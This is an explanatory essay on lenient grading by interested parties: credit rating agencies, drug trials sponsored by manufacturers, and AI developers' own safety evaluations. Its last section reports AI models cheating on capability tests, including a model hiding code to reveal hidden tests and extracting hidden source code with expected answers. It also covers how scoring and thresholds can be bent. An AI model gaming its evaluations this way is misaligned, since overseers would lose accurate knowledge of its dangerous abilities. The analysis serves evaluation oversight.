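If three agencies rate a complex product, and each independently has a 25% chance of rating it too high and a 25% chance of rating it too low, the chance that at least one rates it too high is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. The chance that all three rate it too low is less than 2%. When the issuer can choose which rating to use, chance errors that would otherwise average out become a bias in its favour. An AI developer that commissioned several evaluations and published only the most favourable would benefit in the same way, even if the evaluators were scrupulous.

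Skreta and Veldkamp use this mechanism to explain why a payment system dating from the 1970s caused so much trouble only in the 2000s. When products are simple, the agencies' ratings nearly agree, and an issuer does best by publishing all of them to reassure buyers. Once products are complex enough for ratings to differ, the issuer gains by hiding the worst ones. Complexity also gives the agencies more room for judgement, which makes them easier to pressure. Sales of CDOs backed by such complex products grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006.

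In theory, requiring issuers to disclose every rating would remove the bias. Skreta and Veldkamp doubt that this would work well, because an agency can give informal advice that never becomes a rating, and an issuer can alter a product slightly so that an unwelcome rating no longer applies.

In data on 2,790 CDOs, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Investors had accepted lower interest on the tranches with two ratings because they trusted the second opinion. Shopping alone does not explain this result, because if the agencies had kept to their standards, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer.

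The agencies did not rate these CDOs independently of each other. For 716 of them, Griffin and colleagues could compare the assumptions in each agency's model. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying loans were to default differed by 30.3% on average, yet they almost always gave the same AAA rating. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P typically granted 7% more than its own model allowed. Moody's made the same kind of adjustment when S&P's assumptions were more generous, but only half as large. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse just one deal. The banker brought in another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

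### Reputation and competition

Agencies have long replied that their reputation keeps them honest. Issuers pay for ratings because investors trust them, they argue, so an agency that sold high grades would eventually lose that trust and its customers. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison, which found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P.

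Concern for reputation disciplines rating agencies slowly. Many bonds get their first rating ten or even twenty years before the issuer has to repay them, and defaults are rare, so a lenient rating may go unnoticed for years. A good reputation is also valuable only for the future profits it brings. If a new competitor is going to take some of those profits, an agency has less reason to turn down a fee for a lenient rating today.

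Becker and Milbourn tested this reasoning using Fitch's growth. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, and it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share was higher, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. A 14-percentage-point rise in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when they followed the same companies over time and accounted for changes in their finances.

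Issuers shopping for the highest rating probably didn't cause the rise in ratings, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly every corporate bond sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer pays. The rise was also larger among companies with more debt, which care most about their ratings.

Inflated ratings can still rank safer borrowers above riskier ones while carrying much less information. In one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Some defenders of ratings argue that inflation matters little as long as the ranking holds, but in CDOs the adjustments blurred the ranking too, because the weakest deals received the biggest increases. Even with a perfect ranking, uniform inflation would weaken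 a rule that lets a pension fund buy anything rated BBB− or better, because the rule depends on the level of the grade.

The finding on competition is disputed. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) reexamined the effect of Fitch's market share. They found no relation with ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries, and concluded that competition does not inflate ratings. But an international study by Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and colleagues, described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), found that the global agencies' ratings became more inflated after the agencies lost market power. The evidence leans towards some harm from competition, but the size of the effect in US corporate bonds is uncertain.

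More competition is unlikely to cure leniency while the issuer chooses among the agencies. *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (Patterson, 2014) argues that competition works as usual in this market by serving the paying customers, who want higher ratings rather than more accurate ones. *Race to the Top* (Wang and Xu, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which more agencies lead to more inflation if the issuer publishes the highest rating and pays extra for it. Adding agencies reduces inflation if each can publish without the issuer's consent, because an agency that inflates a rating still risks its reputation but has a smaller chance of winning the fee. The inflation disappears in the model if a third party pays, which is the idea behind central payment and random assignment of auditors.

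### Downgrades that cost the client money

S&P paid $1.375 billion in February 2015 to settle US government claims over its ratings of mortgage products, and Moody's paid $864 million in January 2017. Both recommitted to impartial ratings. They had also maintained that the problem was limited to unusually complex products.

*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, September 2025) looks for leniency in a simpler market: performance-sensitive company loans. The interest rate on these loans rises if the borrower's credit rating falls, so a downgrade immediately costs the agency's client an amount set in the loan contract.

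A $2.25 billion credit line that Disney arranged in 2005 shows why such contracts are useful for research. A downgrade from A+ to A would not have changed Disney's interest rate, but a further downgrade to A− would have raised it by 0.01 percentage points, costing Disney up to $225,000 a year. An impartial agency should be no more reluctant to make the second downgrade than the first.

Herpfer and Maturana studied 1,988 loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, a borrower had about a 2.6% chance of a downgrade. When a downgrade would have raised the borrower's interest rate by about 0.12 percentage points more (one standard deviation), the chance was 0.67 percentage points (26%) lower, and downgrades that did occur came 155 days later. The agencies were especially reluctant to downgrade when their own rating determined the interest rate, and when the client was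 likely to be more profitable for them.

Downgrades were still rarer under steep penalties when Herpfer and Maturana followed individual loans over time, and when they ignored the first two years, in which a company's private knowledge of its prospects should matter most. So the pattern probably does not arise just because companies that expect to do well accept steep penalties, which would make downgrades rarer without any leniency. Downgrades were also concentrated where they cost the borrower less among oil, gas and mining companies affected by the 2014 and 2015 collapse in commodity prices, when companies facing steep penalties would have found it hard to hide bad news from the agencies. In loans whose interest rate depended on accounting figures instead of ratings, steeper penalties did not make downgrades rarer.

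Each of these tests has weaknesses, but it is hard to think of one innocent explanation that fits them all. Together they are the best evidence here that concern for reputation does not fully stop the agencies from inflating ratings, even in a mature market with ordinary corporate borrowers.

The S&P settlement made no detectable difference, but Herpfer and Maturana's data end in December 2016, less than two years after that settlement and before the Moody's settlement. Still, the agencies' reluctance was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, through the financial crisis and the threat of lawsuits that followed.

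Readers who know that ratings are lenient can discount them, and the banks that made these loans seem to have done so. Their spread over the benchmark interest rate was about 6% larger when the average penalty for a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. This extra charge shrank once the banks began selling the loans to investors such as mutual funds, which usually know less about the borrower, although this result is based on only 75 loans. Banks also tended to sell loans with larger penalties sooner. The lenders best placed to challenge a lenient rating therefore had little reason to do so.

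## Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

A company that wants to sell a new drug must show regulators that it works, usually by running randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients at random to treatments, such as the new drug or a placebo, and compare how each group does. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average and that industry pays for about 70% of trials. The organisation testing a drug is therefore often the one that hopes to sell it.

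Many drug companies accept blinding, a constraint that the UK's teachers and the rating agencies did not have. Blinding means hiding from graders whose work they are judging or which result someone wants. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who received which treatment, so the assessors cannot favour the company's drug, even unconsciously. Drug trials therefore give an idea of how much score inflation remains when an interested grader controls nearly everything except the scoring.

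### What the sponsor decides

The company that pays for a trial, called the sponsor, usually chooses what to compare its drug with. Most drugs look better against a placebo or a weak competitor than against the best existing treatment. *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,533 trials that three leading medical journals published between 2015 and 2019. Of the industry-funded trials, 45.5% used a placebo, compared with 23.5% of the others. Oostrom found that sponsors of psychiatric drugs also tended to test them against weaker competitors than other researchers did.

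The sponsor can also influence the doses and the choice of patients, which researchers decide before anyone scores a patient. Oostrom describes a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy. A 1996 review without company funding concluded that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial which concluded that the herb did not work for major depression. Its researchers complained that earlier studies had used inadequate doses of the antidepressant. Critics replied that Pfizer's patients were too severely depressed for the herb to help.

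Another decision is what to measure. In Hughes and colleagues' sample, 48.5% of industry-funded trials relied mainly on a surrogate outcome, such as a blood test that stands in for actual illness, compared with 35.9% of the other trials.

The sponsor often analyses the data as well. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* reports that 47% of 600 highly cited trials published after 2018 involved industry analysts. Hughes and colleagues describe GlaxoSmithKline's trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The first publication, in 2001, reported that the drug worked significantly better than a placebo. When other researchers reanalysed the raw data in 2015, they found no benefit on any outcome specified in advance, and they found serious side effects that the company had played down.

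The sponsor of a trial may decide whether to publish it. Governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu after trials funded by its maker, Roche, suggested that it prevented serious complications. A later review found that 60% of the patient data from the main treatment trials was unpublished. With those data included, the drug was less effective at preventing complications than Roche's published trials had suggested.

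### What the Cochrane ratios mean

In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which combines 75 papers on whether sponsorship affects results. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

The review's risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked. The last column of the table shows what each risk ratio would mean if 60 out of 100 studies without industry sponsorship had the feature in question.

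| Feature of the study | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Industry-sponsored studies with it, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 76 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 80 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 50 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 75 |

The ratio of 0.83 suggests that some companies described their findings more generously than the data justified, but it comes from only six papers. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions.

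A company may pay only for trials it expects to succeed, so these ratios do not measure leniency. It can also get more favourable results by comparing its drug with a placebo. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found positive main results in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of other trials. The gap was 14 percentage points among trials that compared the drug with another active treatment, and 9 points among trials that compared it with a placebo or nothing. Both gaps were smaller than the overall one and neither was statistically significant, so the choice of comparator may explain part of the overall difference.

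### The same two drugs under different funders

Oostrom avoided much of this problem by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, the drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, made by its competitor Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of them. Three other trials compared the same two drugs without Wyeth as sole funder, and Effexor did better in only one.

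Three trials are too few to support a general conclusion, so Oostrom assembled 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 treatment arms (groups of patients given the same treatment). An arm counted as sponsored if the drug's manufacturer or marketer had paid for the trial or had certain other ties to it, such as employing one of its authors.

Paroxetine provides a simple example of the calculation. The table shows the average share of patients who responded to treatment, meaning their depression score fell by at least half, in trials comparing the drug with a placebo.

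| Who sponsored paroxetine | Responded to paroxetine | Responded to placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its maker or marketer | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Neither | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The sponsorship effect is 16 − 2 = 14 percentage points. Subtracting the placebo response matters because patients in the sponsored trials improved more even without the drug. Oostrom repeated this comparison for 42 combinations of treatments, and the drug did better with sponsorship in 31.

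To combine the evidence, Oostrom used a regression, which in simplified form is:

drug's lead = typical lead for that drug in that pairing + sponsorship effect + adjustments + chance

The "lead" is how far an arm outperformed the placebo or, if there was none, the least effective arm. The adjustments account for publication date and rating scale. Oostrom measured leads in standard deviations, which allows results from different scales to be combined. The sponsorship effect was 0.17 standard deviations, or 49% of the average lead of 0.35. This is the source of the finding that a drug appears about 50% more effective when its maker sponsors the trial.

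The average lead of 0.35 includes the placebo and least effective arms, which are compared with themselves and so have a lead of zero. The remaining arms had a larger average lead, and 0.17 is a smaller share of it. The 50% figure therefore doesn't mean that half of a typical drug's benefit is illusory, nor does it mean that 50% more patients recovered.

Sponsorship also raised the chance that a drug was the most effective treatment in its trial by 28 percentage points, compared with an average of 39% across all arms. The effect was larger in comparisons where every trial had industry funding (0.25) than in those that included trials without it (0.16). Incentives could explain this difference, because two rival companies push the result in opposite directions, while a university may not care which drug performs better.

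Companies tend to sponsor trials early in a drug's life, when an unusually lucky result may have helped it reach the market. Limiting the analysis to trials published after approval reduced the effect only slightly, to 0.15. Giving larger trials more weight reduced it to 0.10. For antipsychotics alone, the estimate was 0.09, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence is strongest for antidepressants.

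Sponsorship also made more difference for drugs that sold more widely, as we would expect if higher stakes make evaluators more lenient. However, favourable trials may have increased those sales.

### Good blinding did not remove the effect

According to Cochrane, industry-sponsored studies were more likely to have satisfactory blinding, yet their results were still more favourable. Hughes and colleagues also found that 47% of industry-funded trials were double-blind and 82% had positive main results, compared with 25% and 54% of other trials. In Oostrom's data, every trial was double-blind, and sponsored drugs still did better. Much of the effect must therefore arise before the scoring, when researchers design the trial, or after it, when someone decides what to do with the results.

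Blinding can still reduce leniency in scoring, and experiments comparing blinded with unblinded assessors measure this effect more directly. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, a study of trials of cholesterol-lowering statins, found that well-blinded trials were less likely to favour the drug under test. But after accounting for blinding, the odds of a favourable result were still about 20 times higher when that drug's maker paid for the trial. The estimate is very imprecise (confidence interval 4 to 93), but even the lower end is a large effect.

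Oostrom looked for signs that sponsors had designed trials to suit their drugs. Adjusting for the dose, the trial's length and size, and the patients' age, sex, initial severity and dropout rate barely changed the sponsorship effect. In a separate test, these features together predicted only 4% of the effect, although the margin of error allows for as much as 45%. Sponsors may also have influenced things that Oostrom could not observe, such as how closely staff monitored patients. The method compares only trials of the same drugs, so by design it excludes any advantage a sponsor gains by testing its drug against a weak rival.

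### The trials that nobody saw

The other possibility is selective reporting, publishing favourable results and leaving out unfavourable ones, as borrowers do when they shop for ratings. Suppose a company runs four trials of its drug against a rival. The drug wins two of them by 6 and 3 points and loses the others by 1 and 4, so its average lead is 1 point. If the company publishes only the two wins, the published average lead is 4.5 points, even if all four trials were well blinded.

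Oostrom tested for selective publication using 77 unpublished trials that earlier researchers had obtained from regulators, companies and other sources. When a sponsored drug did better by one standard deviation, its trial was 15 percentage points more likely to be published. For drugs without sponsorship, the increase was 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. About 85% of trial arms in each group came from published trials, so sponsors published about as often as other researchers, but their decisions depended more on the results.

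Other evidence suggests that companies do not withhold trial results more often than other sponsors overall. *How Much Participant Outcome Data Is Missing from Sight* followed 308 trials submitted to a German ethics committee. Only 54% were published, and commercial trials were more common among the published ones. Hughes and colleagues found that 78% of industry-funded trials had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry, compared with 41% of the others. A company's overall publication rate therefore does not reliably show whether it is hiding unfavourable results.

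Oostrom estimated how much smaller the sponsorship effect would be if the data included all the missing trials. Among 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in the data, which suggests that about four trials exist for every one with results there. Oostrom added copies of the known unpublished trials to stand in for the missing ones.

| Unpublished trials added to the data | Reduction in the sponsorship effect |
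|---|---|
| Each known trial once | 20% |
| Each known trial four times | About 50% |
| Enough copies to make the whole sample four times as large | About 90% |

The 90% figure depends on the assumption that many missing trials resemble the 77 known ones, but some registered trials without results may never have been completed. Selective publication probably explains a substantial part of the effect, but the exact share is uncertain.

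### Registering trials in advance

Pre-registration means putting a trial and its planned outcomes on a public record before enrolling the first patient. A sponsor can still decline to publish, but others can see that the trial took place and whether the outcome in any final paper is the one the researchers originally planned. Since July 2005, a group of leading medical journals has required registration as a condition of publishing new trials.

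In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. In a separate comparison, it was 0.19 among unregistered trials and close to zero among registered ones, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. Registration may not explain all of the decline, because attitudes to openness were changing at the same time, and in 2007 the United States passed a law requiring researchers to report the results of many trials. But compliance with that law has been poor, and Oostrom cites a 2020 investigation that found no fines had ever been imposed.

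Registration works only if someone compares the plan with the publication. Rufato, Prado and colleagues (2026), in *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain*, examined 430 trials of painkillers after wisdom-tooth removal and found accessible registrations for only 70. In 27 of those, the published outcomes differed from the registered ones, most often because the researchers had added a secondary outcome. Researchers registered 17 of the 70 trials after they had begun enrolling patients. Sponsored trials were no more likely than others to depart from the plan.

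An AI developer could adopt the same remedy by publishing a list of planned safety tests, with the model version and scoring rules for each, and later accounting for every test on the list.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Several recent studies report no significant link between sponsorship and results, but most are too small to rule one out. Guimarães, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 178 hand surgery trials. The main result was favourable in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones, a ratio of 1.26, which is almost the same as Cochrane's 1.27. But only 32 of the trials were industry-funded, so the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points either way.

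Rufato and colleagues also found no significant link between sponsorship and positive results, although 87% of sponsored trials and 78% of unsponsored ones had statistically significant results. Their test included trials whose funding was unclear or unreported, which made up almost half the sample. Comparing only the sponsored and unsponsored trials would give a borderline result, and it would be hard to interpret because 88% of the sponsored trials included a placebo, compared with 58% of the unsponsored ones.

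In *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy*, Kakazu, Assis and colleagues (2025) found that the measured benefit of online insomnia treatments was not related to how closely the researchers were tied to the developer, although studies with such ties tended to have weaker methods. Only 12 of the 28 comparisons involved any tie. Another small study, *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, suggests otherwise. It found positive results in 10 of 15 industry trials and 15 of 35 trials led by independent investigators.

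A more serious challenge comes from the review that supplied Oostrom's antidepressant trials. In *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues (2018) found no substantial difference in response rates by funding. They caution that few trials lacked industry funding and that many did not disclose their funders. Their review also included a large amount of unpublished data, which should shrink the sponsorship effect if selective publication causes much of it. They also found that the same drug appeared more effective, by a factor of 1.18, when it was the new treatment under test than when it was the older comparator. The new treatment is often the sponsor's, so this pattern could partly reflect sponsorship.

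Larger studies across medicine suggest that the funder's control over a trial matters more than its money. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined comparisons of similar trials, 2,725 in all. Overall, commercial funding made no significant difference. But where there was a high risk that the funder had influenced the trial, the treatment's effect was exaggerated by 12% on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with Oostrom's 49% because it uses a different scale. If a drug really multiplies a patient's odds of improving by 1.5, an exaggeration of this size would make the figure about 1.7, a 70% increase in the odds instead of 50%.

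*Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* also suggests that the funder's control over a trial matters. Results favoured the drug in 81% of trials where the funder owned the data and the right to publish, and in 63% where it did not. This is weak evidence by itself, because it covers only 82 trials and does not adjust for differences between the drugs. Readers can increasingly check who had control, because the current guidance on reporting trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, recommends that researchers describe the funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting.

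Hughes and colleagues want readers to judge a trial by its methods, not its funder, and Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt take a similar position in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*. This is reasonable if readers can see every trial of the drug and know why the sponsor chose its comparator. But the usual quality checks cover one published trial at a time, so a company can pass all of them while withholding its unfavourable trials.

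## Where a developer's own safety evaluation leaves room for leniency

A drug company that cannot influence how a trial is scored can still choose the drug to compare against, the outcome to measure and the results to publish. An AI developer that tests its own model makes similar choices, and usually scores the test as well. The table lists these choices in the order they arise, with the sign that leniency would leave in each case, though each sign can also have an innocent cause.

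| Choice | Trace that leniency would leave |
|---|---|
| Which risks and tests to include | Tests disappear from the reports as models begin to pass them |
| Which version of the model to test | The tested version differs from the one on sale, or refusals count as inability |
| How much effort to put into elicitation | Scores are still rising when testing stops, or outsiders get more out of the same model |
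| How to score odd runs | The rule changes from one model to the next, or the report gives only one total |
| Where the threshold lies and who applies it | Results fall just short of the threshold, or exemptions appear after a model crosses it |
| What to publish | A test that the developer ran or promised has no published result |

### Choosing the tests and the version of the model

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety rules of 12 companies. Nine of the companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, such as hacking and biological weapons, and most do not explain why they left others out.

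Developers also change the tests for a given risk. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it replaced older tests of whether a model can speed up AI research with longer, more realistic tasks. It then rated all three sizes of the model (Sol, Terra and Luna, from largest to smallest) below "High" on this risk. "High" is the level below "Critical" in OpenAI's rules. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6* (2026), complains that because OpenAI changed its methods, many of its scores can't be compared with earlier ones. But old tests stop being useful once every new model passes them. Mowshowitz also reads the new results as a clear but incremental gain over earlier models, so the change probably did not hide a large jump in ability. A developer can remove the doubt by running both sets of tests on the old and new models.

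The choice of which version to test matters most when a model has safeguards. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should test a model both with and without its safeguards, because they should make a different decision for each combination of results.

| Dangerous ability without safeguards? | Refuses dangerous requests with safeguards? | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Probably safe to sell, and even to let people download |
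| No | No | May be safe for now, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Yes | Yes | May be safe to sell with restrictions, but not to let people download |
| Yes | No | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, Google had published Gemini 1.5's dangerous-capability results only for the version with safeguards, and Anthropic had tested Claude 3 and 3.5 only in a "low-refusal" version. OpenAI had reported results for both types of version for o1.

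Refusals still make some results hard to interpret. One of OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-5.6 covered unwritten laboratory know-how, and Mowshowitz thinks refusals were the main thing holding the scores down. Once the scores are corrected for refusals, GPT-5.5 and Terra both pass the threshold for expert performance. The correction didn't change the verdict, because OpenAI already rated the models "High" for biology, but it could have for a model near the cutoff for that rating.

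A developer may also rely on tests of an earlier model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a February 2026 update to Google's Gemini 3 "Deep Think". The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's rules require a new evaluation after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. The timing suggests that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along, and Google has records that would show whether it had.

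Test settings can change the result even for a single model. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power for each answer. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its tests of disallowed content and mental health at the lowest reasoning setting it offers customers, because most people use the model that way. This is a sensible way to measure typical behaviour, but it reveals less about behaviour at higher settings.

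### How hard the testers try

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported an accurate score that understated the danger. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as the model's performance at that budget, not the limit of its ability.

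The software around the model, known as a scaffold or harness, also affects the score. It gives the model tools, keeps track of earlier steps and may let it retry after a mistake. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, describes an optimisation task with a threshold of a 100-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic published this figure although it made it harder to clear the model as safe, which is good evidence that the company made an effort on that task. The figure does not show how much the scaffold would have raised scores on other tasks.

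### Three results from the same runs

Testing often produces runs in which a model gets the right answer in the wrong way. METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much results can depend on how those runs are scored.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it should complete half the time. The length of a task is how long it takes a skilled person, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR gives the model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each task six times. It then fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

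chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *s* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

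Suppose a model's six runs on one task consist of two honest successes, one honest failure and three cheats. Its success rate is 33% if the cheats count as failures, 67% if the grader discards them, and 83% if they count as successes. METR got very different time horizons for Sol when it applied these three rules across all the tasks.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
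|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model, the tasks and the runs are the same. Other sources of error are usually much smaller. METR wrote in January 2026 that its margin of error had typically been a factor of about two in each direction, though it was growing as models outgrew the tasks. Estimates of human working time also add some uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

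Each rule can be defended. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which suits someone who wants to know how much honest work a model can do. But a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task properly, so this rule can understate a dangerous ability. Discarding the runs avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although skill at breaking test software is itself relevant to hacking.

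The choice also changes how Sol compares with its rivals. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

METR did not build Sol, and it published all three figures in a report that OpenAI had to approve. The spread therefore reflects discretion rather than bias, and shows how far a grader with a stake in the outcome could have moved the result without changing any of the runs. A developer that published only the 11.3 hours could truthfully say that it had followed the standard method.

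METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so even an outside evaluator's assessment depended partly on the developer's own results.

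Sol is an extreme case, but not the only one. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. In a smaller example, Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a web-research test. It reran those problems with the leaked answers blocked, and the published score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. A high score on that test is good advertising, so the correction went slightly against Anthropic's interest.

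Evaluators must find these runs before scoring them. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then check. A developer that let an AI judge decide instead would add another risk, because such judges may favour their own maker's models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat, so there may be fewer such runs in future.

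### Drawing the line and publishing the result

A numerical threshold leaves less room for interpretation, but a developer can still decide that it does not apply. Gallagher recounts that in August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said that the limit did not cover a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. One score just under the limit proves little, but an exemption announced for a model that had exceeded it is a possible sign of leniency to look for.

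Developers can also remove a threshold. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft rules set specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4 exceeded them in hacking tests when it came out in July 2025. The final rules, published the next month, left those thresholds out.

Readers can disagree about what a threshold means when it is defined in words. In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for hacking, a rating that appeared to require safeguards against the model acting against its users' intentions. OpenAI said the wording of this requirement was ambiguous, and that it intended the safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Gallagher reports that two outside critics, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous, but no independent body could settle the matter before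 release.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ruled out the "Critical" level in hacking partly because Sol could not produce a working exploit of critical severity against any of a set of well-protected software projects. Mowshowitz accepts that Sol fell short, but thinks OpenAI's bar is a little too high. For biology, OpenAI ruled out "Critical" because no model exceeded the "indicative threshold" on any of three tests of the ability to design new pathogens. The results may be sound, but OpenAI chose the tests, the thresholds and the rule for combining them.

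Discretion can also lead to a stricter verdict. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it treated the model's reasoning version as "High" for biology despite having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Interpretation matters more as the tests become too easy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026, it judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one task and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview.

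The developer then decides what to publish. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Outsiders could notice the omission only because xAI had made its commitment public.

### What a developer gains and loses by leniency

An unfavourable verdict can delay a developer's revenue and give rivals time to catch up. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy would have required the company to slow down if a model crossed certain thresholds before adequate safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky, who is not a neutral witness, does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

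Governments can add to the pressure. OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to customers the White House had approved, and Mowshowitz cites reporting that the government had asked for the staggered release. If officials hold back models that look dangerous, a developer has another reason to conclude that its own model isn't dangerous.

Several things discourage leniency. If a developer clears a model that later causes serious harm, it may face lawsuits and regulators, and customers may stop trusting its reports. Its own staff may object, resign or go public. Some companies have made it easier for staff to raise concerns. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for its commitments on speaking up, which include an anonymous channel for reporting breaches and protection from retaliation.

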